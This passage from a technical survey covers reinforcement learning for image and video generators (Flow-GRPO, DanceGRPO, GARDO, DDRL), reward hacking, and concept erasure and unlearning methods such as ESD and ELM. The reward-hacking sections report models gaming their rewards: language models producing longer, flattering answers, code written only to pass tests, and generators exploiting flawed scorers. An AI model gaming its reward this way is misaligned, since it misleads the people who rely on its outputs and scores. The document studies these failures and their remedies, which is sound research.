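| GenEval, position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| GenEval, types of object absent from training | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Drawing 5 or 6 objects after training on 2 to 4 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Text rendering | 0.59 | 0.92 |

GPT-4o scored 0.84 on GenEval, but the comparison favors the tuned model, because its training prompts came from GenEval's own scripts and the same detector provided both the rewards and the final grades. Tests on new objects and larger numbers are more informative, and they also show clear gains. On a separate benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, the score for the relative positions of objects rose from 0.29 to 0.54, although the score for textures fell slightly.

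Without the drift penalty, the model still reached 0.95 on GenEval, but an automated measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77, compared with 4.01 when the penalty was used.

GRPO also did better than DPO when both had fresh data. Liu, Liu and colleagues ran DPO on the best and worst image in each group and, every 40 steps, updated the model that generated the images. This version of DPO beat the one with fixed data and came second to Flow-GRPO. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the other early adaptation, compared methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using HPS, a model of human preferences. The original model scored 0.239, DPO 0.241, ReFL 0.357 and GRPO 0.365. ReFL trains the generator by passing gradients back through the reward model, so it can't use a reward that has no gradient, such as an object count. In both papers, the developers of the GRPO method ran the comparison and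 judged it on the reward used in training.

### One reward for many steps

Flow-GRPO gives the same advantage to every denoising step of an image. If the layout is good but a late step smears the details, training still reinforces that step whenever the image scores above its group's average. Language models have this problem too, since every token in an answer shares one advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a second reward model that scores each reasoning step. This is harder for images, because most reward models were trained on finished images and cannot reliably score a half-denoised one.

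Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, get around this with the deterministic sampler that Flow-GRPO had to replace. From any noisy image, that sampler leads to exactly one finished picture, which an ordinary reward model can score. Deng and colleagues finish the picture from every point along the path, and reward each step with the change in score:

$$\Delta R_t=R_{t-1}-R_t$$

Suppose pictures completed from four successive points in the generation process score 20, 22, 21 and 23. The gains for the three steps between those points are +2, −1 and +2, so training can discourage the middle step even though the image turned out well. GRPO then compares each step's gain with the gains of the other images in the group at the same step.

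The step-by-step rewards also showed that the random sampler can add too much noise. With Flow-GRPO's noise setting, nearly every image lost reward at one of the last steps because the noise did damage that the remaining steps couldn't repair. Deng and colleagues therefore adjust the noise separately for each step until about as many images gain reward as lose it.

DenseGRPO scored 0.95 on text rendering, compared with Flow-GRPO's 0.92, and 0.97 on GenEval, where Flow-GRPO's 0.95 left little room for improvement. The gain was larger on PickScore, the model of human preferences from the previous section. The original model scored 21.72, Flow-GRPO 23.31 and DenseGRPO 24.64. However, the separate measure of image quality was slightly lower than with Flow-GRPO on all three tasks. Generating the extra pictures also takes time. Twenty training steps needed 19 GPU-hours when the sampler finished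 each picture properly. Jumping to the end in one step cut this to 11, but made the rewards so inaccurate that the result was worse than Flow-GRPO's.

*DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a reward model from a diffusion model, which can already interpret noisy images, and uses it to score several candidates directly at each step. Training needed 2.5 times fewer steps than ordinary GRPO with the same reward model, but the method requires first training the reward model, here on 1.4 million comparisons.

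### Why the clipping rule fails

On a language model, clipping stops the probability of a good answer from rising too far in one update. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that clipping almost never did this in Flow-GRPO. The share of probability ratios above the upper limit was zero at every denoising step. Many ratios fell below the lower limit, but only at the last step. Clipping therefore limited some of the push away from bad images but none of the push towards good ones.

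Their explanation starts from the Gaussian form of each step. If an update moves the mean by $\Delta\mu=\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_\theta$, the ratio is

$$\log\rho=-\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2s_t^2}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot z}{s_t}$$

The first term is always negative, so the ratio tends to fall below 1. The second is random and averages zero. Both grow in magnitude as the step's noise $s_t$ shrinks. At a step with $s_t=0.4$, a shift of 0.02 in the mean typically changes the ratio by about 5%, so a limit of 10% rarely applies. At $s_t=0.1$, the same shift typically changes the ratio by about 20%, and the limit applies more often than not.

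The average of $\log\rho$ is below zero for any two different distributions, including those over tokens, so Wang and colleagues overstate the contrast when they present the negative term as a difference between Gaussian steps and tokens. The image model differs in that the size of the effect follows a fixed noise schedule, so no single limit suits every step. The measured clipping rates are better evidence of the failure than the derivation is.

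GRPO-Guard removes the negative term and the dependence on $s_t$:

$$\log\hat\rho=s_t\left(\log\rho+\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2s_t^2}\right)=-\Delta\mu\cdot z$$

It also reweights the steps, because the gradients in Flow-GRPO were about 20 times larger at some steps than at others. The correction reduced this difference to about 2.5 times, and ratios then crossed the upper and lower limits about equally often. The next table compares training with and without it, in runs without a drift penalty. "Quality" is the average score from three automated judges not used in training, scaled so that the original model scores 1.

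| Model and reward | Trained score, plain | Trained score, corrected | Quality, plain | Quality, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5 Medium, text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, text rendering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The correction preserved the gains and prevented most of the damage, except in the first row, where quality still fell by 11%. Better clipping makes the model optimize the reward more slowly, but it can't fix a reward that gives high scores to the wrong outputs.

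*UniGRPO* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to train a model that first reasons in words and then draws by flow matching. A single reward for the finished picture trains both parts. The text part uses standard GRPO, while the image part uses GRPO-Guard's corrected ratio and a different drift penalty, which directly compares the velocities of the trained and reference models. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the usual penalty for the same change in velocity is 81 times smaller at $t=0.9$ than at $t=0.1$, which leaves the noisy early steps almost free to drift. Since both parts share the same prompts and reward, the need for these changes seems to come from the denoising process, but Liu, Ye and colleagues didn't test whether the text part would also benefit from them.

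### Video and its cost

Xue and colleagues applied GRPO to HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, on 64 H800 GPUs. The rewards were ratings from VideoAlign, a model that rates clips. Those same ratings rose from 4.51 to 7.03 for visual quality and from 1.37 to 3.85 for motion. The paper describes the motion increase as a gain of 181%, but VideoAlign's ratings can be negative, so percentages mean little.

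For video, DanceGRPO also starts all the clips in a group from the same noise, because with different starting noise, training became unstable and the model exploited the reward. The clips then differ only because of the randomness added during sampling.

The main obstacle is cost. According to He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Flash-GRPO*, tuning a video model with 14 billion parameters typically takes hundreds of GPU-days per experiment, largely because training computes gradients through the network at many denoising steps. Flash-GRPO trains on a single step per clip. A simple version of this idea, which picks the step at random for each clip, was unstable for two reasons. Adding randomness does more harm at some steps than at others, so a clip could score badly because of its step and not because of anything the model did. Flash-GRPO therefore uses the same step for every clip in a group.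 The size of the gradient also depends on the step, by a factor of

$$\lambda(t)=\frac{\sqrt h}{\sigma_t}+\frac{\sigma_t\sqrt h\,(1-t)}{2t}$$

With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, this factor is nine times larger at $t=0.1$ than at $t=0.9$. Flash-GRPO divides it out, which addresses much the same imbalance as GRPO-Guard does.

He and colleagues report about a sixfold reduction in training compute. They also trained the smallest Wan2.1 model for 350 GPU-hours with each method and compared the results on VBench, a video benchmark separate from the reward. Flash-GRPO raised the score for aesthetic quality from 65.46 to 66.43, and the score for drawing the right objects from 88.8 to 90.0. Ordinary Flow-GRPO scored 65.79 and 87.9. Both methods changed the benchmark scores far less than the DanceGRPO ratings might suggest.

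### Training without the ratio

The random sampler, the corrected ratio and the rescaled gradients all exist to supply GRPO with something like a token probability. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, argue that a denoising model doesn't need one. Their method generates a group of images with any sampler, including a deterministic one, and scores them. It then adds fresh noise to each finished image, as Diffusion-DPO does, and trains the network with its original loss, weighted by reward:

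$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Big[w_i\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{anc}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

A positive weight $w_i$ trains the network to denoise towards a good image, and a negative weight pushes it away from a bad one. The second term keeps the network close to an "anchor", such as the original model. Without it, a negative weight can keep lowering the loss as the network's errors grow, as can also happen when DPO pushes against rejected images. DiffusionNFT, an earlier method, sets $\beta$ to a positive constant minus $w_i$, so the two weights always add up to that constant and the loss can't fall without limit. Choi and colleagues show that DiffusionNFT and two other recent methods, RAM and AWM, lead to updates of this form, although their developers started from different theories.

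If this approach holds up, much less of GRPO transferred to image generators than one would expect from the name. Language models and image generators can both learn from the relative scores of several outputs for one prompt. The probability ratio and its clipping rule suit a model that outputs token probabilities, but in image generators they may have added computation unnecessarily.

The savings in compute are easier to establish than the gain in quality. For a batch of 256 clips on the small Wan2.1 model, velocity matching took 5.8 GPU-hours, against 13.5 for Flow-GRPO and 14.5 for DanceGRPO. A full run of velocity matching took about 525 GPU-hours, against about 6,171 for DanceGRPO by extrapolation. Part of the saving comes from training without classifier-free guidance, which requires two predictions at every step.

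The tuned model scored 84.1 on VBench without guidance. The original scored 76.0 without guidance and 83.1 with it, so most of the improvement came from learning to do without guidance. DanceGRPO scored 79.5, but that figure comes from another paper, which used different sampling settings and rewards. Choi and colleagues added a reward for movement because their other rewards had led the model to produce almost motionless clips. Without the movement reward, velocity matching scored 80.4, less than a point above DanceGRPO.

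## Reward hacking in text, images and video

GRPO and similar algorithms can raise almost any score, so the quality of the result depends on how well the score matches what people want. A reward model is trained on a limited set of human comparisons, and its predictions are reliable only for outputs similar to those in the set. Training moves the generator towards the outputs that score highest, including unusual ones that the reward model overrates. The score then keeps rising while real quality falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

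Rule-based rewards fail slightly differently. A detector that counts giraffes may count correctly in every picture and still give an ugly one the maximum score, because it measures only the count.

### How quality falls as a language model drifts

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton therefore used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They tuned language models against less accurate "proxy" reward models and recorded both scores as the models drifted from their starting point. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ from the original model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

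$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The score rises, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls. The formula also implies that the whole gain has gone by the time $d$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, whatever the constants. Larger language models performed better overall, but they peaked at about the same drift and had a similar gap between the two scores.

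*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve for DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's choices as the measure of quality. These methods have no separate reward model, so overoptimization can occur without one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the same law and examines how the peak depends on the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. This matters in practice because a developer has a fixed amount of data and must decide how much drift to allow.

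### What the hacked outputs look like

| Reward | What raises the score | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Text: human preference | Longer answers, flattery | Accuracy, brevity |
| Text: automatic tests of code | Code written to pass the tests | The actual task |
| Images: human preference | Vivid, oversaturated colours | Realism, correct objects |
| Images: object detector | Simple scenes built around the object | Variety, realism |
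| Video: motion | Flicker, camera shake | Visual quality |
| Video: match to the prompt | Superficial cues from the prompt | Plausibility, motion |

Length is a persistent source of reward hacking in text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that small models relied on length more than large ones did. Correcting the training objective for length did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse.

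The image rows draw on a typology by Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They tuned Janus-Pro, a unified model that generates images as a sequence of tokens, on different rewards and measured how the other scores changed. Training on the preference model HPS produced striking colours but lowered the scores for correct objects. Training on an object detector, or on a language model that checks the picture against the prompt, made the objects more accurate, but the scenes became plainer and scored lower for beauty. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier results, but the pictures still looked oversaturated.

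Every reward that Hong and colleagues tried also led to structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images, with one image in each pair clean and the other visibly flawed, and scored them with eight existing reward models. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, about what chance would give. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. MANIQA, a measure of image quality, scored the flawed image higher in 122 pairs, so training on it alone could encourage artifacts.

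ArtifactReward is meant to reduce reward hacking by adding a second reward, the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic search refined the wording of the question using about 200 example images, and the resulting reward picked the clean image in 80% of pairs. With the larger Janus-Pro model, training on HPS alone lowered realism, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.55 to 0.47, while adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66. With the smaller model, HPS alone raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45, so a flawed reward can apparently improve a weak generator even when it harms a stronger one.

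Janus-Pro's images developed the same garish colours as those of diffusion models tuned on similar rewards, even though Janus-Pro does not work by removing noise in steps. This suggests that the reward causes the colours, rather than the way the model generates images.

*Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a video model can raise its motion score through rapid flicker or an unsteady camera. Using GRPO to train the small Wan2.1 model on visual quality, motion and match to the prompt together raised the motion score from 0.291 to 0.302 and the prompt score from −1.91 to −1.17, but lowered visual quality from 3.45 to 3.41. These changes are small, but the model lost visual quality even while being trained on it, because the weighted total of the three scores still rose.

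Li and colleagues also used the reward model VideoAlign to score 2,000 real videos, grouped by subject. Real videos should be about equally good whatever they show, but VideoAlign's scores varied widely between subjects, with a coefficient of variation of up to 55.84. A generator could therefore score higher by changing the subject. The coefficient was 3.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general vision-language model. They take this as a sign of fairness, though a model that gives nearly every video the same score would also have low variation.

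TaRoS changes the weight of each part of the reward during training. A part counts for more if the clips in a group have reached a reasonable standard on it and it still separates good clips from bad. This also addresses a second problem in video GRPO, where scores within a group bunch together as training goes on and leave mostly noise to learn from. With TaRoS, all three scores rose. In a study of visual quality, 65 raters preferred the model trained with TaRoS in 52% of judgements and the original Wan model in 17%.

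### Loss of variety

Reward training also narrows what a model produces, and this can happen even when no single output looks wrong. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, explain why with the exact solution from the section on DPO. For two outputs to the same prompt,

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\,e^{(r(x_1)-r(x_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose people like two pictures equally and the original model generates them equally often, but the reward model scores the first one 0.2 higher. With a drift penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the tuned model generates the first picture about 7.4 times as often as the second, or 88% of the time that it generates either one. A weaker penalty makes the imbalance worse. The same calculation applies to two equally good answers from a chatbot.

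He, Ye and colleagues measured image variety as the average distance between pictures generated from the same prompt, using features from a separate vision model. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on object composition without a drift penalty lowered this distance from 21.84 to 15.6. *PRDP* (2024) reports a more extreme case, in which an image model was trained without a drift penalty on the names of 45 animals, with an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt as the reward. The model came to produce similar images for all 45 animals.

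The GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues covers several direct remedies. DiverseGRPO clusters each group of images by meaning and gives a bonus to images in small clusters, which raised a standard measure of variety by 13% to 18% without loss of quality. DisCo penalises similar faces within a picture to reduce "clone faces", the tendency to give everyone in a crowd the same features, and the share of unique faces rose from below 50% to 98.6%.

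### Drift penalties

The oldest remedy is to penalise distance from the original model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that, in language models, this penalty raised the proxy score at a given amount of drift but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty acted much like stopping the training earlier.

The image results mostly fit this. *PRDP* kept its pictures faithful to the prompts by adding a penalty, and Flow-GRPO's penalty preserved most of its image quality, as the previous section described. However, penalties make gains slower or smaller. *iADD* (2026) compared methods at equal reward and at equal variety, and found that a penalised version resisted hacking but did not perform as well as iADD's own method without a penalty.

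The penalty can also fail outright. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, point out that training measures drift on the tuned model's own half-denoised samples. As these samples become strange, the original network has to make predictions about noisy images unlike any it learned from, so staying close to those predictions guarantees little. Small shifts at each denoising step can also add up over the whole path. When they trained a video model with a much stronger penalty than usual, the measured drift levelled off, but noise textures still appeared in the videos.

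Classifier-free guidance causes a problem that ordinary chatbots don't have. Some newer methods train without guidance, so the penalty ties the model to the unguided original, which can be far worse than the guided version people use. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the image model Z-Image scores 0.258 on GenEval without guidance and 0.667 with it. The paper therefore adds a term that preserves the part of each update that agrees with the pretrained model's guidance. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) instead penalises distance from the guided original, with a strength that depends on each image's reward.

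### Penalising only the suspicious images

Most high-scoring images deserve their scores, so a penalty on all of them wastes training. GARDO, the method from He, Ye and colleagues, penalises only about 10% of each batch. It looks for images that score much higher on the training reward than on two other reward models, LAION's aesthetic score and ImageReward:

$$U(x)=w(x)-\tfrac12\big[w_1(x)+w_2(x)\big]$$

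Here $w(x)$ is the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares it beats on the other two rewards. When the training reward is text rendering, an image that beats 90% of the batch on it but only 20% and 30% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.65 and probably receives the penalty.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever drift exceeds a threshold or enough steps have passed, because an old reference would hold back later progress. To reward good images that differ from the rest, it multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by its distance from the nearest other image in the group. It doesn't adjust the advantages of below-average images, so the model can't gain from images that are merely unusual.

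The table compares runs of 2,000 steps on GenEval. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that played no part in the training.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

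GARDO recovers most of the lost quality without giving up accuracy, but its HPSv3 score is still below the original model's. The ordinary penalty produced the best-looking pictures, and Flow-GRPO's penalised version also reached 0.95 with longer training, so GARDO's main advantage over it may be speed.

GARDO also helped the model draw numbers of objects outside the training range. After training on one to nine objects, the model drew exactly ten in 38% of attempts under GARDO, compared with 28% under GRPO without a penalty, 9% under GRPO with a strong penalty and 1% for the original model. He et al. leave open whether the method can scale to video, where running extra reward models takes more compute.

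Language-model developers have tried a similar idea, training several reward models and trusting the score less where the models disagree. *GARDO* also tests a simpler change taken from work on language models. It stops dividing GRPO's advantages by the standard deviation, so that trivial differences in reward no longer look large. On its own, this change raised the HPSv3 score only from 6.73 to 6.91.

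### Anchoring to real data

Ye and colleagues respond to their own criticism of drift penalties by taking the measurement off the model's samples altogether. Their method, DDRL, adds the ordinary diffusion training loss on real videos, or on videos generated before tuning began. For a noisy version $\tilde x_t$ of such a video, the loss at each step is

$$\mathcal L=\lVert\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2-A\,\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$$

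The first term keeps the model able to denoise good video, without requiring a reference model in memory. The second term pushes the model towards its own high-reward samples, as usual. Ye and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this objective has the same kind of optimum as ordinary penalised training, with the data distribution in place of the original model. The practical version leaves out a transformation of the reward that the proof relies on, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to it.

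The experiments took more than a million GPU-hours and included about ten thousand blind human votes. These results are for the smaller of two Cosmos2.5 video models, trained on VideoAlign. "Votes" is the method's share of wins against DDRL minus DDRL's share, in percentage points.

| Method | Reward, text to video | Votes | Reward, image to video | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.408 | −22.9 | 0.079 | −4.2 |
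| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | −10.5 | 0.254 | −6.4 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | −6.7 | 0.069 | −13.0 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | 0 | 0.177 | 0 |

DanceGRPO earned the highest rewards on both of these tasks, but voters preferred DDRL's videos. They also preferred DDRL to DanceGRPO in the other six combinations of model, task and reward that Ye and colleagues tested, though in some by only three to five points.

DanceGRPO did better in the votes than the paper's examples of overcoloured, static clips suggest. In seven of the eight combinations, it lost to DDRL by a smaller margin than the untuned model did, which suggests that much of its improvement was real. But in a separate vote that compared DanceGRPO directly with the untuned model, people preferred the untuned model's videos. Ye and colleagues had to stop some of the competing runs early to limit hacking, so the amount of training may explain the difference.

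Ye and colleagues note that recent work on language models also combines fine-tuning on data with reinforcement learning, and that their proof carries over to autoregressive models. Adding a fine-tuning term to DPO, as described in the section on preference pairs, follows similar reasoning.

### A reward model that keeps learning

All these methods keep the reward model fixed while the generator learns to exploit its weaknesses. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) update the reward model during training. Whenever generated images score higher on average than a set of high-quality reference images, they treat this as a sign of hacking and train the reward model to tell the two sets apart, with the reference images as the good examples. The generator then continues training against the updated reward model.

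The adversarial method raised Stable Diffusion 3's PickScore from 21.70 to 22.78, almost matching the 22.82 reached by Flow-GRPO without a drift penalty. With the penalty, Flow-GRPO reached only 21.84. Although the top two scores were nearly equal, human evaluators preferred the adversarial method's image quality to that of unpenalised Flow-GRPO in 70% of comparisons.

A fixed rule measures text-rendering accuracy and can't be retrained in this way, so Mao and colleagues added a reward for similarity to the reference images. Accuracy matched Flow-GRPO's 0.91, and evaluators preferred the look of the resulting images in 85% of comparisons.

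Another version replaced the preference model with a small classifier, built on the general vision model DINO and trained to recognise reference images. People preferred its pictures to the original model's for beauty 72% of the time. But its GenEval score rose only from 0.61 to 0.69, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.95 when trained directly on that score.

The reference images came from Qwen-Image, another image generator, so part of the gain may come from imitating it. Imitation can't explain the whole gain, since the DINO version beat ordinary fine-tuning in more than 70% of human comparisons. The nearest practice for language models is to collect new human comparisons on the tuned model's answers and retrain the reward model on them. That is slower and more expensive, but it uses people's judgments instead of assuming that a fixed set of references is best.

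### The same mechanism, but different things to look for

Reward hacking occurs in language models, in a token-by-token image generator, and in diffusion models for images and video, so it doesn't depend on the architecture. The remedies are broadly similar, apart from the adjustments for guidance.

Some researchers think visual models are more vulnerable to reward hacking than language models. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video model to solve mazes and found that it exploited the vision-language model used as a judge. The paper attributes this to the continuous, high-dimensional nature of video, and argues that text is easier to check. The experiment didn't include a text model, so it can't show which kind of model is more vulnerable.

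He, Ye and colleagues likewise contrast images with mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. But a program can also check the number of objects in an image, and models hack that check too. The difference may be how much of what people want the check covers. A correct answer is most of what they want from a mathematics problem, but the right number of objects is only a small part of what they want from a picture. Essays and advice are closer to pictures in this respect.

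People can spot many visual failures, such as a third arm or a flickering background, more easily than failures in text, and a few hundred votes may be enough to expose a misleading score. Flattery is harder to catch by voting because the raters are the ones being flattered. Loss of variety is hard to notice in either medium, since each picture or answer can look fine until someone compares many outputs for the same prompt.

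## Concept erasure: a method that went from image generators to language models

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning change which outputs a model tends to produce, but they don't aim to delete what it learned from its original data. Developers would rather a model couldn't produce some material at all, such as explicit images, a living artist's style or knowledge useful for making a pathogen. They could filter the training data, but they would have to retrain from scratch whenever they found a new problem. Filters on prompts and outputs don't require retraining, but anyone who downloads an open model can switch them off. Concept erasure changes the weights of a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. For language models, researchers usually call this unlearning.

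### Guidance in reverse

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only the name of the concept and no training images. It aims to make an image less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

$$p_\theta(x)\propto\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

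Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose two images are equally likely before erasure, and the model would give the label "Van Gogh" a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.01 for the second. With $\eta=1$, the second image becomes 90 times as likely as the first.

A diffusion model doesn't output labels, but Bayes' rule replaces $p_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x)$ with $p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,p_{\text{ref}}(c)/p_{\text{ref}}(x)$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm removes everything that doesn't depend on the image, including the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

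$$\nabla\log p_\theta(x)=\nabla\log p_{\text{ref}}(x)-\eta\,\big[\nabla\log p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big]$$

The network's noise prediction is an estimate of this gradient, up to scale. ESD therefore trains the new model, when it receives the concept's name, to predict

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

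This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a negative strength. In each training step, the model being tuned produces a partly denoised picture of the concept. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that picture with and without the concept's name, and the tuned model learns to match the target that the formula gives from these two predictions. Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, with one picture per step.

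Ordinary guidance then amplifies the edit. With $\eta=1$ and a guidance strength of 7.5, the sampler steers away from the concept 7.5 times as strongly as the edited prediction would by itself, as long as training has left the unprompted prediction unchanged.

ESD comes in two main variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network. It mostly acts when the prompt names the concept, so it suits erasing an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and acts regardless of the prompt, so it suits erasing nudity, since many prompts that produce nude images never mention it. However, when ESD-u erased Van Gogh's style, it also altered images in other artists' styles.

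Another family of methods skips the denoising process and edits the cross-attention weights directly. As Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, summarise it, these methods look for new weights $W'$ that minimise

$$\sum_{e}\lVert W'\tau(c_e)-W\tau(c_a)\rVert^2+\sum_{p}\lVert W'\tau(c_p)-W\tau(c_p)\rVert^2$$

where $\tau$ is the text encoder. The first sum makes the network treat an erased concept $c_e$, such as a named actor, like a harmless anchor $c_a$, such as "a man". The second keeps its treatment of other concepts $c_p$ unchanged. This is a least-squares problem, which some methods, such as Unified Concept Editing (UCE), solve exactly without generating any pictures.

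### The same formula for words

In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues write that ESD inspired their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). Rohit Gandikota and David Bau worked on both methods.

ELM relies on the fact that a language model can act as a classifier. If a passage becomes more likely after the prefix "Here is a text about biology", the model in effect associates it with biology. ELM uses two prefixes, one that presents the writer as an expert in the dangerous subject ($c_-$) and one that presents the writer as a novice ($c_+$). It then reweights each possible next token:

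$$p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x_i\mid x_{<i})\left(\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i\mid c_+,x_{<i})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i\mid c_-,x_{<i})}\right)^{\eta}$$

On a log scale, and leaving out constants and the earlier tokens $x_{<i}$, the two methods look like this:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ESD:}\quad &\log p_{\text{ref}}(x)-\eta\,\big[\log p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big]\\
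\text{ELM:}\quad &\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_i)-\eta\,\big[\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_i\mid c_-)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_i\mid c_+)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

ESD compares the model's predictions for the concept with its predictions for an empty prompt. ELM compares predictions under an expert prefix with those under a novice prefix, and if the novice prefix were empty, the two formulas would be the same.

Consider a vocabulary of just two tokens, a technical term and an everyday word, with $\eta=1$:

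| | Technical term | Everyday word |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the novice prefix | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| After the expert prefix | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Original × novice ÷ expert | 0.083 | 1.125 |
| Rescaled to add up to one | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The technical term's probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.07. With an empty novice prefix it would fall only to 0.4, so the novice prefix causes most of the drop in this example.

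The formula was easy to adapt to language models because they provide every probability that ELM needs. By contrast, adapting DPO and GRPO to images required substitutes for a probability that diffusion models can't readily provide. The difficulty with ELM was keeping the rest of the model intact. A diffusion model given a meaningless prompt usually still draws a coherent picture, but a language model pushed away from a subject can start producing gibberish.

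ELM therefore trains on passages about the dangerous subject (5,000 for biosecurity) and adds a second loss term that preserves the model's predictions on unrelated text. For smaller models, a third term trains the model on fluent continuations generated from the reweighted probabilities; larger models stayed fluent without it. In tests on the small model Zephyr-7B, removing the second term reduced general-knowledge scores to chance, and removing the third raised the perplexity of the model's answers, as measured by another language model, from 11.0 to 29.8 (lower is more fluent).

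### What ELM achieved

The main tests use four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%. WMDP covers knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, and MMLU covers general knowledge. RMU, an earlier unlearning method, scrambles a model's internal activations on dangerous text.

| Model | Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original | 71.2 | 45.3 | 62.1 |
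| | RMU | 49.4 | 37.0 | 40.1 |
| | ELM | 33.3 | 26.6 | 57.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 |
| | ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 |

On Llama3-8B, ELM removed about four-fifths of the biosecurity score above chance and lowered the general-knowledge score by five points. The instruction-tuned version lost only two points of general knowledge. ELM's lead over RMU depends a good deal on the model. On Zephyr-7B, the two methods' scores are nearly equal, and ELM's advantage is fluency, with a perplexity of 10.9 against RMU's 24.8. Gandikota and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and better settings for RMU might have narrowed the gap on Llama3-8B.

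They also trained simple classifiers on Zephyr-7B's internal activations to look for traces of the answers, and accuracy was close to chance at every layer. But they warn that a model could keep harmful knowledge their tests don't detect, which would create a false sense of security.

### Image generators that predict tokens

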